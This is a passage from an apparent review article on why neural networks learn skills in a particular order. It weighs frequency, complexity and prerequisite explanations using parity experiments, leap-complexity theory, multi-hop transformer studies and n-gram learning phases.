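Learning the common skill then appears to unlock the rare one. With no waste, the rare skill gets 9% of the learning at the start, because its gradient is 0.1 out of a total of 1.1. When the common skill has 1% left to learn, its gradient is 0.01 and the rare skill's is 0.063, so the rare skill gets 86%. The rare skill's progress has sped up more than ninefold, although nothing in the equation makes the common skill a prerequisite.

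Plain gradient descent on the same problem passes through the same 63%, because each $u_i$ also shrinks at a rate proportional to $p_i$. But learning of the rare skill doesn't speed up afterwards. The table compares the two, counting a skill as learned when 1% is left and setting $N_0$ to zero.

| Frequency of the rare skill relative to the common one | Rare skill left to learn when the common one has 1% left | Learning time of the rare skill relative to the common one, Resource model | The same, plain gradient descent |
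|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10% | 1.05 | 2 |
| 1/10 | 63% | 1.5 | 10 |
| 1/100 | 95% | 1.9 | 100 |
| 1/1,000 | 99.5% | 2.0 | 1,000 |

When a task is a tenth as frequent, the model gives a learning time 1.5 times as long, but the parity network took about twice as long. One likely reason is that parity gradients are tiny until the network gets close to the right bits, so the rare task can't get a 37% head start.

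If the frequencies differ enormously and there is no waste, the Resource model reduces to a third and simplest model, the Domino model. In this model, learning of each skill starts exactly when the previous skill is finished, and every skill takes the same amount of time. When a skill is learned therefore depends only on its place in the order.

With waste, rarity again has a large effect on learning time. Once the network has learned the common skills, the sum in the denominator becomes small and $N_0$ dominates, so a very rare skill progresses at a speed proportional to its frequency. With $N_0$ at 0.01, a skill a thousand times rarer than the common one takes 46 times as long to learn, compared with twice as long when there is no waste. In the simulations, $N_0$ rose with noisier gradients and smaller batches. Language contains many very rare skills, and their delay could still be close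 to inversely proportional to their frequency.

### Competition without dependence

Another experiment by Liu, Liu and colleagues separates competition from dependence more directly. A network received two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and had to output the square of each, but $y$ was zero in 99% of the examples. In almost all of 100 runs with different random seeds, the network took at least twice as long to learn $y^2$ as $x^2$. Someone who saw only these timings might think the network learned to square $x$ and then reused the method for $y$.

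The researchers then split the network into two unconnected halves, one for each number. In most runs the two halves now learned at about the same time, so the delay in learning $y^2$ must have come from sharing weights. If squaring $x$ had been helping the network to square $y$, cutting the connections should have delayed $y^2$.

Therefore, if one skill starts to improve as another finishes, this does not prove that it depends on the other. Under an optimizer like Adam, any rare skill may show this pattern after any common one. The components of a composite skill are usually more common than the composite, so public checkpoints would often show the pattern whether or not the model builds the composite from its components. Liu, Liu and colleagues also saw the pattern with a parity task that did combine two others, and they needed a control task to distinguish this case from one without dependence.

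They also tried to apply the theory to language. If a model learns rare skills late because they get too little of the gradient, giving their examples more weight should speed up training. Since nobody can list the skills in web text, they used a token's loss as a stand-in for rarity. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, for 10,000 steps and weighted each token by its own loss during the first part of training. The gain was largest when they did this for the first 2,000 steps, and continuing for longer reduced the gain or even slowed training down. They suspect that the extra weight was going to noise tokens, which no amount of training would make predictable. This is a weak test of the frequency explanation, because a high loss may equally mean that a token is hard to predict.

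### Simple functions first

The complexity explanation draws on simplicity bias, the finding that networks trained by gradient descent often compute a simple function early in training and a more complicated one later. Researchers have seen this in many types of network and have proposed various mechanisms for it.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) measures the simplicity of a function by how few units a network needs to compute it. A unit is a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head, depending on the type of network. The paper shows that a wide network with small starting weights can behave at first as if it had one unit, then two, and so on. The loss stays nearly flat before each new unit comes into use, and then drops.

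The flat stretches occur near saddles. A saddle is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero, even though some small changes would still lower the loss. If a network with one unit has reached the best solution it can, adding a second unit with all its weights at zero leaves the network's function unchanged, and in the networks studied, the gradient is still zero. A two-unit network can therefore stall at the best one-unit solution, and a three-unit network can likewise stall at the best two-unit solution.

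Between saddles, the network tends to stay simple. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they remain identical and act as a single unit. Exact equality would never arise by chance, but small starting weights can bring a network close to it.

In a linear network, which can only add up weighted inputs, the weights at first grow exponentially in the directions where input and output are correlated, and they grow faster where the correlation is stronger. If two directions have correlation strengths of 1 and 0.5 and their weights start at 0.001, the weights in the weaker direction reach only about 0.03 by the time those in the stronger direction reach 1. At that point, the weights of all the units point in almost the same direction, so the units together act like a single unit.

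In a simplified form of attention, the heads separate because their growth resembles the equation $dv/dt = v^2$, in which larger values grow disproportionately faster. If one attention head starts at 0.002 and another at 0.001, the second has only reached 0.002 when the first reaches 1. The random starting weights determine which head takes the lead.

Zhang and colleagues checked several consequences of this difference. Making all the correlations equally strong removed every flat stretch after the first in linear networks, but only shortened them in simplified attention. Adding attention heads sped up learning because it brought the largest starting weights closer together, while widening a linear network made little difference.

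### The whole function and the single skill

These results are about the complexity of everything the network computes, which grows during training. They don't imply that the last piece it adds is more complex than the first. In the linear network, each new direction adds one unit of complexity. The network learns directions with stronger correlations first, and each correlation is an average over the training examples. Other things being equal, a pattern that occurs more often has a stronger correlation. So in this case, the theory of simplicity predicts that equally simple pieces are learned in an order that depends partly on frequency.

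Explaining why models learn the gerund in capitals after the ordinary gerund would require showing that the capitalized form needs more units, and the theory doesn't include such counts for language skills. The results on saddles also hold for deep networks, but the account of how weights grow covers only two-layer networks and is partly heuristic. Networks that start with large random weights generally don't learn in stages.

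The one-at-a-time order also depends on the optimizer. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) derives, for deep linear networks, that a recent optimizer called Muon learns features in parallel when it computes each gradient from the full training set, but one after another when it uses small batches. With small batches, the gradients are small compared with the noise, so the average step becomes roughly proportional to the gradient, as in ordinary gradient descent. $N_0$ has a similar effect in the Resource model, where enough noise also restores progress in proportion to the gradient.

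### Longer and longer word sequences

The broadest evidence from real language models is about how much of the preceding text their predictions reflect. An $n$-gram is a sequence of $n$ words. In "on the other hand", the 1-gram probability of "hand" is its share of all words, the 2-gram probability is how often it follows "other", and the 4-gram probability is how often it follows "on the other". Predicting from longer $n$-grams takes more context, so it seems fair to call it more complex.

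*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared the probabilities from 1,418 checkpoints with $n$-gram probabilities counted from the models' own training data. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion weights and included Mamba and RWKV, which are not transformers. In every kind of model, the predictions first came to resemble 1-gram probabilities, then 2-gram probabilities, and so on up to 5-grams. As the resemblance to longer $n$-grams grew, the resemblance to shorter ones declined, most of all in the larger models.

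They also fitted the models' predictions with a combination of 1-gram probability, 5-gram probability and the similarity in meaning between a word and its context. The weights changed in three phases. The weight on 1-grams first rose steeply, then fell while the weight on 5-grams rose, and finally both settled. At the peak of the first phase, the three measures accounted for 86% to 98% of the variation in the predictions, depending on the model.

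The order was the same across random seeds and types of network, so it is unlikely to depend on the starting weights or to be specific to transformers. The timing varied with model size. Larger Pythia models generally went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of two GPT-2 sizes went through them later. The evidence for Mamba and RWKV comes only from small models trained on about 2 billion tokens.

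The finding that models learn short word sequences before longer ones is weaker support for the complexity explanation than it seems, because frequency could produce the same order. A five-word sequence can't be more common than any of the shorter sequences inside it. If a model needs a certain number of examples to learn what follows a sequence, it will learn the short ones first because they are more frequent. The finding also doesn't rule out prerequisites, since a model might use what it knows about "other hand" to learn about "on the other hand". Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting text may itself impose the order, which is compatible with all three explanations.

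Models trained on OpenWebText saw about a quarter as many tokens per step as the Pythia models and generally entered each phase in fewer steps, so they needed far fewer tokens. This fits badly with the simplest version of the frequency explanation, in which a skill takes a fixed number of examples. But it is weak evidence, because the models' training data and settings also differed.

### What makes one skill more complex than another

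A common objection to the complexity explanation is that complexity has no agreed definition. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several measures of simplicity that are not equivalent. Under some, a function is simple if it varies slowly as the input changes, and under others, if small changes to the input hardly affect the output. Still others are based on the length of the function's shortest description.

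Description length and sensitivity can give very different results for the same function. The parity of ten bits has a very short description, since one line of code computes it, but it is as sensitive as a function of ten bits can be, since flipping any one bit always changes the answer. Someone who chooses the measure after seeing the learning order can therefore call parity simple or complex, whichever fits. Calling a skill complex because networks learn it late would be even worse, since the claim that complex skills are learned later would then be true by definition.

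The complexity of a language skill depends on whether we count operations or facts. Turning "run" into "RUNNING" takes two operations, while translating "run" into Spanish could count as one, which would make translation the simpler skill. But a model can apply the same two operations to almost any verb, while translation requires it to know thousands of separate words, so translation is much more complex if we count facts.

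Experimenters can fix the measure of complexity before training if they choose a suitable task. In a parity task, the natural measure is the number of hidden bits, $k$. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) explains the difficulty of parity with a theorem that learners using only statistical averages over the data need exponentially many of them in the worst case. The paper also cites a recent proof by Shoshani and Shamir that networks with one hidden layer fail in a way that gets exponentially worse as $k$ grows.

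With $k$ fixed in advance, the complexity explanation makes a testable prediction. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained a network on three equally frequent parity tasks that used entirely separate bits. Two of the tasks had two hidden bits each, and the third had four. The network learned the four-bit task long after the other two. Rarity can't explain the delay, and neither can dependence on the two-bit tasks, because their answers were no use for the third. So complexity can delay a skill by itself. However, the number of hidden bits is only a starting value, because a four-bit parity becomes easier if the network has already learned its two halves. Conditional complexity takes this into account.

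### What each explanation predicts

Frequency, complexity and prerequisites often predict the same learning order, so telling them apart takes experiments that change something, such as how often a composite skill appears in the training data. If the skill was learned late because it was rare, making it more common should bring it forward. If it was late because it was complex, making it more common should make little difference to its place in the order. If it strictly requires a component skill, more examples can bring it forward only as far as the point where the network learns that component.

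Removing the component's data is the most informative change, but only if it is replaced with data for an unrelated skill that is just as common and takes as much training. In the Resource model with no waste, deleting a common skill halves the learning time of a very rare one, because the rare skill no longer has to wait. Deleting a real prerequisite has the opposite effect, slowing the learning of the skill that depends on it. Without a replacement, the two effects could cancel out.

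Changing the model or the random seed is the least informative test, because frequency, complexity and prerequisites all predict that most of the order will stay the same. An order that recurs in many models is therefore not in itself evidence for prerequisites.

Each column of the table gives one explanation's predictions for a composite skill, assuming the other two factors have no effect. The last column separates the strong form of the prerequisite explanation, in which the component is necessary, from the weak form, in which it only helps.

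| Change | Frequency | Complexity | Prerequisites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The composite becomes more common and its components don't | The composite comes earlier, possibly before its components | Its place in the order stays the same | Strong form: it may come earlier, but never before its components. Weak form: it may overtake them |
| An equally common and demanding unrelated skill replaces the component's data | The composite's timing stays the same | The composite's timing stays the same | Strong form: the network never learns the composite, unless it can learn the component from other data. Weak form: the composite comes later |
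| A different model or random seed, with the same data | The order stays the same, except among skills of similar frequency; the optimizer changes the gaps | The order stays the same, unless different skills are simple for the new type of network | Strong form: components come first in every run. Weak form: they usually do. Unrelated skills may change places |

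## How learned parts make a composite skill easier to learn

The prerequisite explanation rests on an argument about search. A composite skill is hard to find directly, and its parts are easier. A network that has learned the parts can reuse them, so it has little left to learn. Training on the parts should therefore make the composite learnable, even where training on the composite alone would fail.

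This argument can fail for several reasons. Some composites are easy enough to learn directly. In Minniti and colleagues' experiment, for example, networks often learned the child parities before the parents once the child questions were common enough. A network may also have learned all the parts and still have difficulty combining them.

### Four parities and their combination

Learning the parity of 16 hidden positions is far harder than learning the parity of four. There are 635,376 ways to choose four positions from 64 bits, and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. If the 16 positions fall into four groups of four, and a network can already compute the parity of each group, it only has to find the parity of those four values.

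In a 2025 paper, Michaud and colleagues tested whether training on the components helps networks learn the composite, using a task they call compositional multitask sparse parity. Each of the four components used its own four of the 64 bits, and the composite used all 16 of those bits. The networks were plain feed-forward networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. In one condition, every batch contained 2,000 examples of each component and 2,000 of the composite. In the other, every batch contained only the 2,000 composite examples.

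When the training data included the components, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite within 2 billion examples, and those that succeeded typically needed fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained without the components learned it, even though a full run gave them five times as many composites. Composites made up only a fifth of the examples in the mixed runs. Including the components therefore reduced the amount of training needed, even counting every component example.

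Parity makes this comparison unusually clean. A partly correct guess scores no better than chance, so the composite examples give the network no usable information about the components, and removing the component examples removes its only source of that information. In language, by contrast, every "RUNNING" also shows the model the gerund of "run", so it could still learn about that component without separate examples.

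Thirteen networks failed even with the components in their data, so training on the components didn't guarantee that a network would learn the composite task. Michaud and colleagues ran four configurations, but none replaced the components with parities on unrelated bits. Unrelated parities probably wouldn't help a network find the right 16 positions, but the experiment doesn't rule out some general benefit from varied practice.

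### Stacking the parts, or only finding the right bits

Michaud and colleagues propose stacking as the explanation, in which the first hidden layer computes the four small parities and the second combines them. A network with a single hidden layer has no second layer to combine them, so it should do worse. Only 19 of 40 such networks learned the composite, and they took much longer. Widening the single layer to 361 units gave it about as many weights as the two-layer network, but only 16 of 40 learned the composite, so the advantage of the second layer is probably not just a matter of size.

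But 19 of 40 is still far better than none. Michaud and colleagues note in a footnote that training on the broader data must therefore help in some way other than by combining early-layer features in later layers. One likely explanation is that the network learns from the components which 16 of the 64 bits matter. The parity of 16 known bits depends only on how many of them are 1, and one hidden layer can compute it from their sum without computing any of the four smaller parities.

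If so, practice on the components makes the composite learnable, although the trained network doesn't use the components to compute it. The network would still learn the composite after its components. But practice on other tasks that involve the same 16 bits, grouped differently, might help just as much.

Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived and point out that people train specialised models on narrow data in many domains without trouble. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't need to learn from a broad collection of text first.

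### Staircases and leaps

A line of mathematical work explains why knowing some of the relevant bits makes the others cheaper to find. It writes each bit as +1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1. The parity of a set of bits is then their product, which is +1 if an even number of them are −1. Consider two functions of three bits hidden among $d$ inputs:

$$h_1 = z_1 z_2 z_3, \qquad h_2 = z_1 + z_1 z_2 + z_1 z_2 z_3.$$

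The first function is an ordinary parity. The second is a staircase, in which each term contains the previous term's bits plus one more. Whether a learner can detect that a guess is useful depends on the average, over all inputs, of the guess multiplied by the target. If this average is zero, the guess is useless on its own.

| Guess | Average with $h_1$ | Average with $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 0 | 1 |
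| $z_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| $z_1 z_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| $z_1 z_2 z_3$ | 1 | 1 |
| any irrelevant bit | 0 | 0 |

With $h_1$, the learner gets no signal until it has all three bits together, and with 100 inputs there are 161,700 triples to choose from. With $h_2$, the first bit gives a signal by itself. A learner can try single bits until it finds $z_1$, multiply $z_1$ by each remaining bit until it finds $z_1 z_2$, and then do the same for $z_1 z_2 z_3$. This takes at most 100 + 99 + 98 = 297 guesses. Gradient descent doesn't go through a list of guesses, but the computation it needs differs in a similar way.

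Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, trained the same five-layer network with the same settings on two targets, each using ten hidden bits among 30. One was the product of all ten bits, and the other was a staircase that added shorter terms to that product. The network learned the staircase almost perfectly, picking up the terms in order of length, but made no progress on the ten-bit product alone. This difference is the main evidence that the shorter terms made the ten-bit term learnable, since the order alone proves little.

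Real targets may have missing steps. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure the size of the gaps with what they call leap complexity. Put the terms in some order and count, for each term, the bits that haven't appeared in any earlier term. The largest of these counts is the leap for that order, and the function's leap is the smallest value that any order gives:

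$$\mathrm{Leap}(h) = \min_{\text{orders}}\; \max_i\; \big|S_i \setminus (S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_{i-1})\big|,$$

where $S_i$ is the set of bits in the $i$-th term. The staircase $h_2$ has leap 1 and the product $h_1$ has leap 3. Removing the middle step from the staircase leaves $z_1 + z_1 z_2 z_3$, which has leap 2 because the second term brings in two bits at once.

They conjecture that the number of training steps grows as

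$$d^{\max(\mathrm{Leap}-1,\,1)},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. For a product of eight bits among 100 inputs, this gives $100^7$, or a hundred trillion. Adding the product of the first four bits to the target cuts it to $100^3$, a million, and a full staircase cuts it to about 100. These figures leave out constant factors, so only the ratios between them mean much. The parity experiment of Michaud and colleagues doesn't quite fit the theory, since it uses control bits to separate the tasks, but the nearest equivalent is a target with four 4-bit terms and one 16-bit term. Its leap is 4, compared with 16 for the composite alone.

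Under this measure, a part helps by introducing bits, whether or not the network reuses the part's value. For example, the sum of four bits and their product has a leap of 1, even though it contains no products of two or three bits that could serve as intermediate results. This fits the idea that networks with one hidden layer benefited from the component parities because they learned which bits mattered.

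The general rule is a conjecture supported by experiments, but parts of it have been proved. In *The merged-staircase property* (2022), Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz showed that leap 1 is necessary for a two-layer network, in a particular training regime, to learn from a number of examples proportional to $d$. Leap 1 is also nearly sufficient, except for functions with special coefficients, such as some symmetric functions. For larger leaps, the 2023 proof covers a representative class of functions with normally distributed inputs, and it assumes that the two layers are trained one after the other. In one experiment, the target had terms of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, and the error of a network trained in the ordinary way stayed flat before each new term and then dropped.

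The conjecture also assumes that every training step uses a fresh example. Abbe and colleagues expected that reusing examples would reduce the number needed, and *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) reports that reuse removes the dependence on the leap. So a large gap between a composite and its parts may be much less of an obstacle when training reuses examples.

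Learners other than neural networks also benefit from a staircase. *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025) proves that a kernel machine, fitted several times, finds the part of a function that it can reach by small leaps. In $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_3x_4x_6$, for example, it can reach the first three terms because each adds one new bit, but not the last, which adds two ($x_4$ and $x_6$).

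### Compositions in transformers

A shallow network can compute parity once training has identified the relevant bits, but many composite skills seem to need several operations in sequence. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied a task of this kind in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*. Suppose a model is told in a prompt that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and is asked when John plays. To answer, it has to supply from its weights the fact that quarterbacks play football.

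Their task strings together $k$ such pairs of steps. There are $N$ elements, and each step is a permutation, a rule that sends every element to a different one. The prompt gives the permutations $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_k$, while $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$ are hidden and the network has to learn them. Starting from an element $x$, the answer is

$$f(\sigma, x) = (\sigma_k \circ \pi_k \circ \cdots \circ \sigma_1 \circ \pi_1)(x).$$

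A transformer can compute this with $\log_2 k + 1$ layers. The first layer computes each hop, meaning one hidden permutation followed by one given permutation. The second joins pairs of hops into two-hop results, the third joins pairs of those into four-hop results, and so on, reaching sixteen hops at the fifth layer.

These weights are hard to find from 16-hop examples alone. Wang and colleagues proved that a learner relying on statistical averages over such examples needs either a number of queries or a precision that grows exponentially with $k$. In practice, this means exponential computing time or exponentially many examples. A learner with unlimited computing power would need only about $kN \log N$ examples, so the difficulty isn't a lack of information. As with parity, a partly correct solution is almost uncorrelated with the right answer.

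Adding shorter compositions to the training data removes the exponential training requirement. Wang and colleagues proved this for a curriculum that goes from one hop to two, four and so on, and also for a mixture of all these lengths from the start. The mixture works because the network's layers still learn in order. An untrained layer spreads its attention evenly over all positions, so its output carries no information about the intermediate result. In the idealised version of the training process, this makes the gradient for the next layer exactly zero, so that layer can't begin to learn until the one below has learned its part.

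This derives the strong form of the prerequisite explanation, since the order follows from the gradients. But it depends on a favourable design, in which Wang and colleagues fixed some of the weights in advance to match the known solution and gave each layer its own output for its own number of hops. They also trained a standard transformer with Adam on a four-hop version. It learned from 100,000 mixed examples of one, two and four hops, but failed when they trained it only on four-hop examples.

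### Known facts and costly combinations

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, found that a model that knows the parts still needs substantial further training to combine them. They trained small GPT-2-style models on invented facts, such as who is whose instructor, and on questions that chain these facts together, such as who is the teacher of Jennifer's instructor. The models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. The training data included every individual fact but not the test questions.

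In the larger of two datasets, with 500 people and 20 relations, 20,000 two-hop questions were enough for 99.9% accuracy, while the same number of three-hop questions gave 2.5%. Learning three-hop questions took ten times as many examples, and learning four-hop questions took a hundred times as many. With fifty times as many, accuracy on four-hop questions was still only 6%.

When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, the models learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000. They still had to combine four facts, but each person now had only $20^2$ possible chains of relations instead of $20^4$. The parts were equally available in both cases, so most of the difficulty came from learning to handle all the combinations, not from the length of the chain.

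The models that succeeded reused the facts, working out the intermediate people layer by layer. This fits the claim that networks reuse parts, but here learning to do so took a great deal of training. A model may therefore learn a composite skill long after its last component, and teaching the components sooner would do little to shorten that gap.

Yao and colleagues also tried adding questions with fewer hops. Introducing them in order of difficulty considerably reduced the amount of data needed, though that amount still grew steeply with the number of hops. Mixing them in without an order gave "only modest gains", despite the theorem that a mixture is enough. These results don't strictly conflict. The theorem guarantees success with a number of examples that grows roughly as $k^4 N^6$, which is already about 16 billion for four hops among 20 elements. A standard model also has no separate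 output for each number of hops to guide its layers. Still, the experiment suggests that a self-made curriculum may not appear just because easy and hard examples occur together, as they do in web text.

### Assuming the order and deriving it

Some theories of skill learning assume that skills have prerequisites. Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, arrange skills in levels. Their model first learns concepts from texts. It then counts as having acquired a skill if it has learned at least one concept associated with that skill and has acquired all of its prerequisites at the level below.

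This rule alone can make skills appear late and suddenly. Suppose each skill has five prerequisites of its own, the model acquires basic skills independently of one another, and the necessary concepts are always available. If the model has 90% of the basic skills, it has $0.9^5$, or 59%, of the skills one level up and 7% of those two levels up. Raising the share of basic skills from 90% to 99% raises the share two levels up from 7% to 78%.

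Nayak and Varshney derive a further jump in ability from the way skills combine. Two skills at the same level become linked if they occur together often enough in the training texts and the language model has learned all their prerequisites. The model can then combine any skills that a chain of links connects. As the data grow, separate clusters of linked skills merge quite suddenly into one large cluster, so the ability to combine most pairs appears over a narrow range of scale. Performance on a task that draws on skills from several levels can improve, level off and improve again.

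The theory assumes that no skill can be learned before its prerequisites, so it can show what learning would look like if that were true, but not whether it is true. Sudden improvement in a real model would not confirm that assumption either, since independent skills can also appear suddenly. The results on staircases and on composing permutations are better evidence for dependence because they start from a network and a training rule and derive when the parts must be learned first.

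### Falling loss without an order of skills

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) theorize that a model's competence on combinations of skills improves almost as fast as its competence on single skills, and that the model does not need to master the single skills first.

One theory assumes that each piece of text requires a handful of skills, drawn at random. For example, to work out who "they" are in "The councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", a reader must understand pronouns, causes and how councillors and demonstrators tend to behave. A model's competence on a skill is its success rate on multiple-choice questions about texts that require that skill, and its competence on a pair of skills is its success rate on questions about texts that require both.

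Suppose a model improves from making mistakes on 10% of texts to making them on 5%. If we then join the texts in pairs, at most 10% of the joined texts contain a mistake, so the model does at least as well on joined texts as it once did on single ones. Each joined text requires twice as many skills, which we can treat as a collection of random pairs. Whatever the theory guaranteed about single skills at an error rate of 10%, it therefore guarantees about pairs of skills at 5%.

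Cutting the avoidable loss by a factor of $k'$ gives combinations of $k'$ skills the guarantee that single skills had before. Under the scaling law that Arora and Goyal use, making the model and its data ten times larger roughly halves the avoidable loss. Pairs of skills therefore need one more tenfold increase than single skills to reach the same guarantee, combinations of four need two more, and combinations of eight need three more. With 10,000 skills there are about $10^{32}$ combinations of eight, far more than any training set could contain, so the model must handle most of them without having seen them.

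In this theory, models learn combinations of skills later because they have more chances to fail on a text that needs more skills, not because learning combinations depends on learning other skills first.

Arora and Goyal's conclusion assumes that texts mix skills at random and that performance on the multiple-choice questions closely follows the avoidable loss. They take the fall in loss from observed scaling laws and don't model training. Their guarantee covers most combinations of skills, so a model may still be much worse at particular ones. They leave hierarchical structure among groups of texts to later work.

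Their definition of a combination is also much looser than the one in the parity and multi-hop experiments. They count two skills as combined if the same text requires both, whereas writing the gerund in capitals requires applying one skill to the result of the other. Partial skill often helps with a text about councillors, but it doesn't help with a 16-bit parity, where a network trained on the composite alone stays at chance. The theory doesn't apply to that case because it starts from a loss that is already falling.

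The two sides therefore disagree more about how skills combine in ordinary text than about parity. If partial skill helps with most combinations, the loss on them can fall before the parts are fully learned, and strict prerequisites should be uncommon. If many combinations require applying one operation to the result of another, the staircase and permutation results are the better guide. Scaling laws can't show which kind is more common, because the average loss they describe would fall smoothly in either case.

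## How frequency and existing skills jointly set the order

A rare composite skill can be quick to learn if the network already has its parts, and a common one can be slow if it doesn't. Minniti and colleagues combine both influences in one rule. The time a network needs to acquire a skill is proportional to the skill's conditional complexity divided by its frequency:

$$T_q(I) \propto \frac{\kappa_q(I)}{p_q}.$$

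Here $I$ is the set of skills the network already has, $p_q$ is the frequency of skill $q$, and $\kappa_q(I)$ is its conditional complexity given $I$. Halving the frequency or doubling the complexity doubles the time needed to learn the skill.

### From one gradient step to a learning time

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent. Each step moves the weights by $-\eta g_t$, where $g_t$ is the average of the gradients $g_{x,t}$ of the individual examples $x$. The loss on one example then falls by about

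$$\eta\,\langle g_{x,t},\, g_t\rangle.$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large and positive when two gradients point the same way. An example therefore benefits more from a step when the rest of the data pulls the weights in the same direction as the example does. The formula holds only for small steps because it ignores how the gradient changes during the step.

Suppose the network lacks a skill $q$ but can build it by moving its weights in a particular direction. The examples that require $q$ make up a share $p_q$ of the data and push the weights in that direction with average strength $s_q$. Assume the other examples interfere little, so that their average push along this direction is approximately zero. Each step then moves the weights in that direction by about $\eta\, p_q s_q$ on average.

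If the network has to cover a distance $d_q$ before it can use the skill reliably, the number of steps is

$$T_q = \frac{d_q}{\eta\, p_q s_q}.$$

The rule follows if we write $\kappa_q$ for $d_q/s_q$ and measure time in units that absorb the learning rate. Conditional complexity $\kappa_q$ is thus the distance to the skill, $d_q$, divided by the strength of the push towards it, $s_q$. Learning a component could shorten the distance, because the network already has some of the machinery it needs. It could also strengthen the push, which is probably the larger effect in parity tasks, where examples of the composite give almost no usable signal until the network has found the right bits.

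The formula treats the push as constant, although in parity tasks it grows as the network gets closer. This matters less than one might expect. If the strength depends on the distance $z$ already covered, the time becomes

$$T_q = \frac{1}{\eta\, p_q}\int_0^{d_q}\frac{dz}{s_q(z)},$$

so the integral takes the place of $\kappa_q$ and the time is still inversely proportional to frequency.

The last approximation treats skill acquisition as all-or-nothing, so a half-learned component doesn't help, and conditional complexities change only when the network completes a skill. The network next acquires the skill with the highest $p_q/\kappa_q(I)$ among those whose strict prerequisites it has.

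The frequency explanation is the special case in which every skill has the same complexity, whatever the network already knows. Learning time is then proportional to $1/p_q$, as in the quantization model. If all skills are equally frequent and their complexities don't depend on $I$, the simplest skills come first, which is the complexity explanation. Prerequisites make $\kappa_q$ depend on $I$. If one skill is a strict prerequisite for another, the later skill's complexity is infinite, or too large for the training budget, until the network has learned the earlier one.

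### An invented example with two routes

In a hypothetical example, a component skill has a frequency of 0.02 and a complexity of 10, so the network learns it at time 10/0.02 = 500. A composite skill has a complexity of 60 if the network learns it directly, but only 10 once the network knows the component. If the composite skill has a frequency of $f$, learning it directly takes $60/f$, and learning the component first takes $500 + 10/f$ in total.

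| Frequency of the composite | Direct route | Route through the component | Acquired first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6,000 | 1,500 | Component |
| 0.05 | 1,200 | 700 | Component |
| 0.11 | 545 | 591 | Component |
| 0.2 | 300 | 550 | Composite |

When the composite skill has a frequency of 0.01, the network learns it four times faster by learning the component first than by learning the composite directly. At a frequency of 0.2, the network learns the composite directly before it learns the component. The order switches at 0.12, where the composite is six times as common as the component, because the composite's direct complexity is six times the component's.

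Which skills are prerequisites therefore depends on the data and the training time as well as on the skills. At a frequency of 0.01, a network that trains for 2,000 units of time can't learn the composite without the component. If it trains for 10,000 units, it can, and the component only speeds up the learning. But changing the data can't reverse every order. Since no frequency exceeds 1, a composite with a direct complexity above 500 would be learned after this component in any dataset.

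The third row shows that learning order alone doesn't establish dependence. The network acquires the component at 500 but need not have used it, because it could finish the direct route 45 units later, whereas the route through the component would take another 91.

The example also assumes that the network learns nothing about the component from composite examples. If it learned as much from them as from the component's own examples, a composite frequency of 0.2 would give the component an effective frequency of 0.22. The network would then acquire the component first, at 45, and the composite at 95. Minniti and colleagues count every example that requires a skill towards that skill's frequency, even if the example asks for something else. But whether a composite example requires the component depends on which route the network takes, so one can't always determine the frequency in the rule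 from the dataset alone.

### Parity tasks with known components

Minniti and colleagues tested the frequency half of the rule on 64 independent parity tasks, each with two hidden bits, so the tasks were equally complex at least by that measure. The rank correlation between frequency and acquisition time was −0.80 in one run, −0.77 and −0.71 in two more runs with new starting weights, and −0.71 and −0.63 in two runs where they reassigned the frequencies among the tasks. Frequency clearly matters, but it leaves much of the order unexplained even when the tasks look equally hard.

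For the other half of the rule, they used the parent and child parities described earlier, with 16 parents and 32 children. Three quarters of a child's correct answers are 1, and a network could score well by always answering 1, so they counted a task as acquired only when a measure that corrects for this stayed above 0.8 for five evaluations in a row.

When the child-to-parent frequency ratio rose from 1.1 to 5, the order shifted from parents first to mostly children first, as the rule predicts. At a ratio of 2, parents still nearly always came first. The 96 cases come from only three random seeds, so they are far from independent, but a shift this large is very unlikely to be due to the choice of seeds.

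Under the rule, the typical child was two to five times as complex to learn directly as its parent. This small gap makes sense given how the tasks combine. With bits written as +1 and −1, the child's answer is a sum that includes the parent's parity, the child's own two-bit parity and their product. Each two-bit parity gives a signal by itself, and once the network has found both, the product involves no new bits. By the leap measure of Abbe and colleagues, both child and parent are leap-2 functions.

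Raising the composite's frequency reversed the learning order in Minniti and colleagues' task because the composite was easy to learn directly. The result doesn't show that the same would work for composites in general. The composite of four 4-bit parities in Michaud and colleagues' experiment is very different, because its examples give no signal for learning any of its parts. Networks trained only on those examples never learned it.

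Minniti and colleagues also fitted acquisition times in a deeper hierarchy of 60 tasks. Time was proportional to frequency to the power −0.98, very close to the −1 in the rule, and frequency alone accounted for 91% of the variation in a logarithmic fit. Each further level of depth made a task take about 14% longer at the same frequency, and including depth raised the share to 93%. The small effect of depth could mean that each task needed little beyond what the network had already learned. It could also mean that the network learned the deeper tasks directly and that they were only slightly harder, so Minniti and colleagues don't treat the result as evidence of strict prerequisites.

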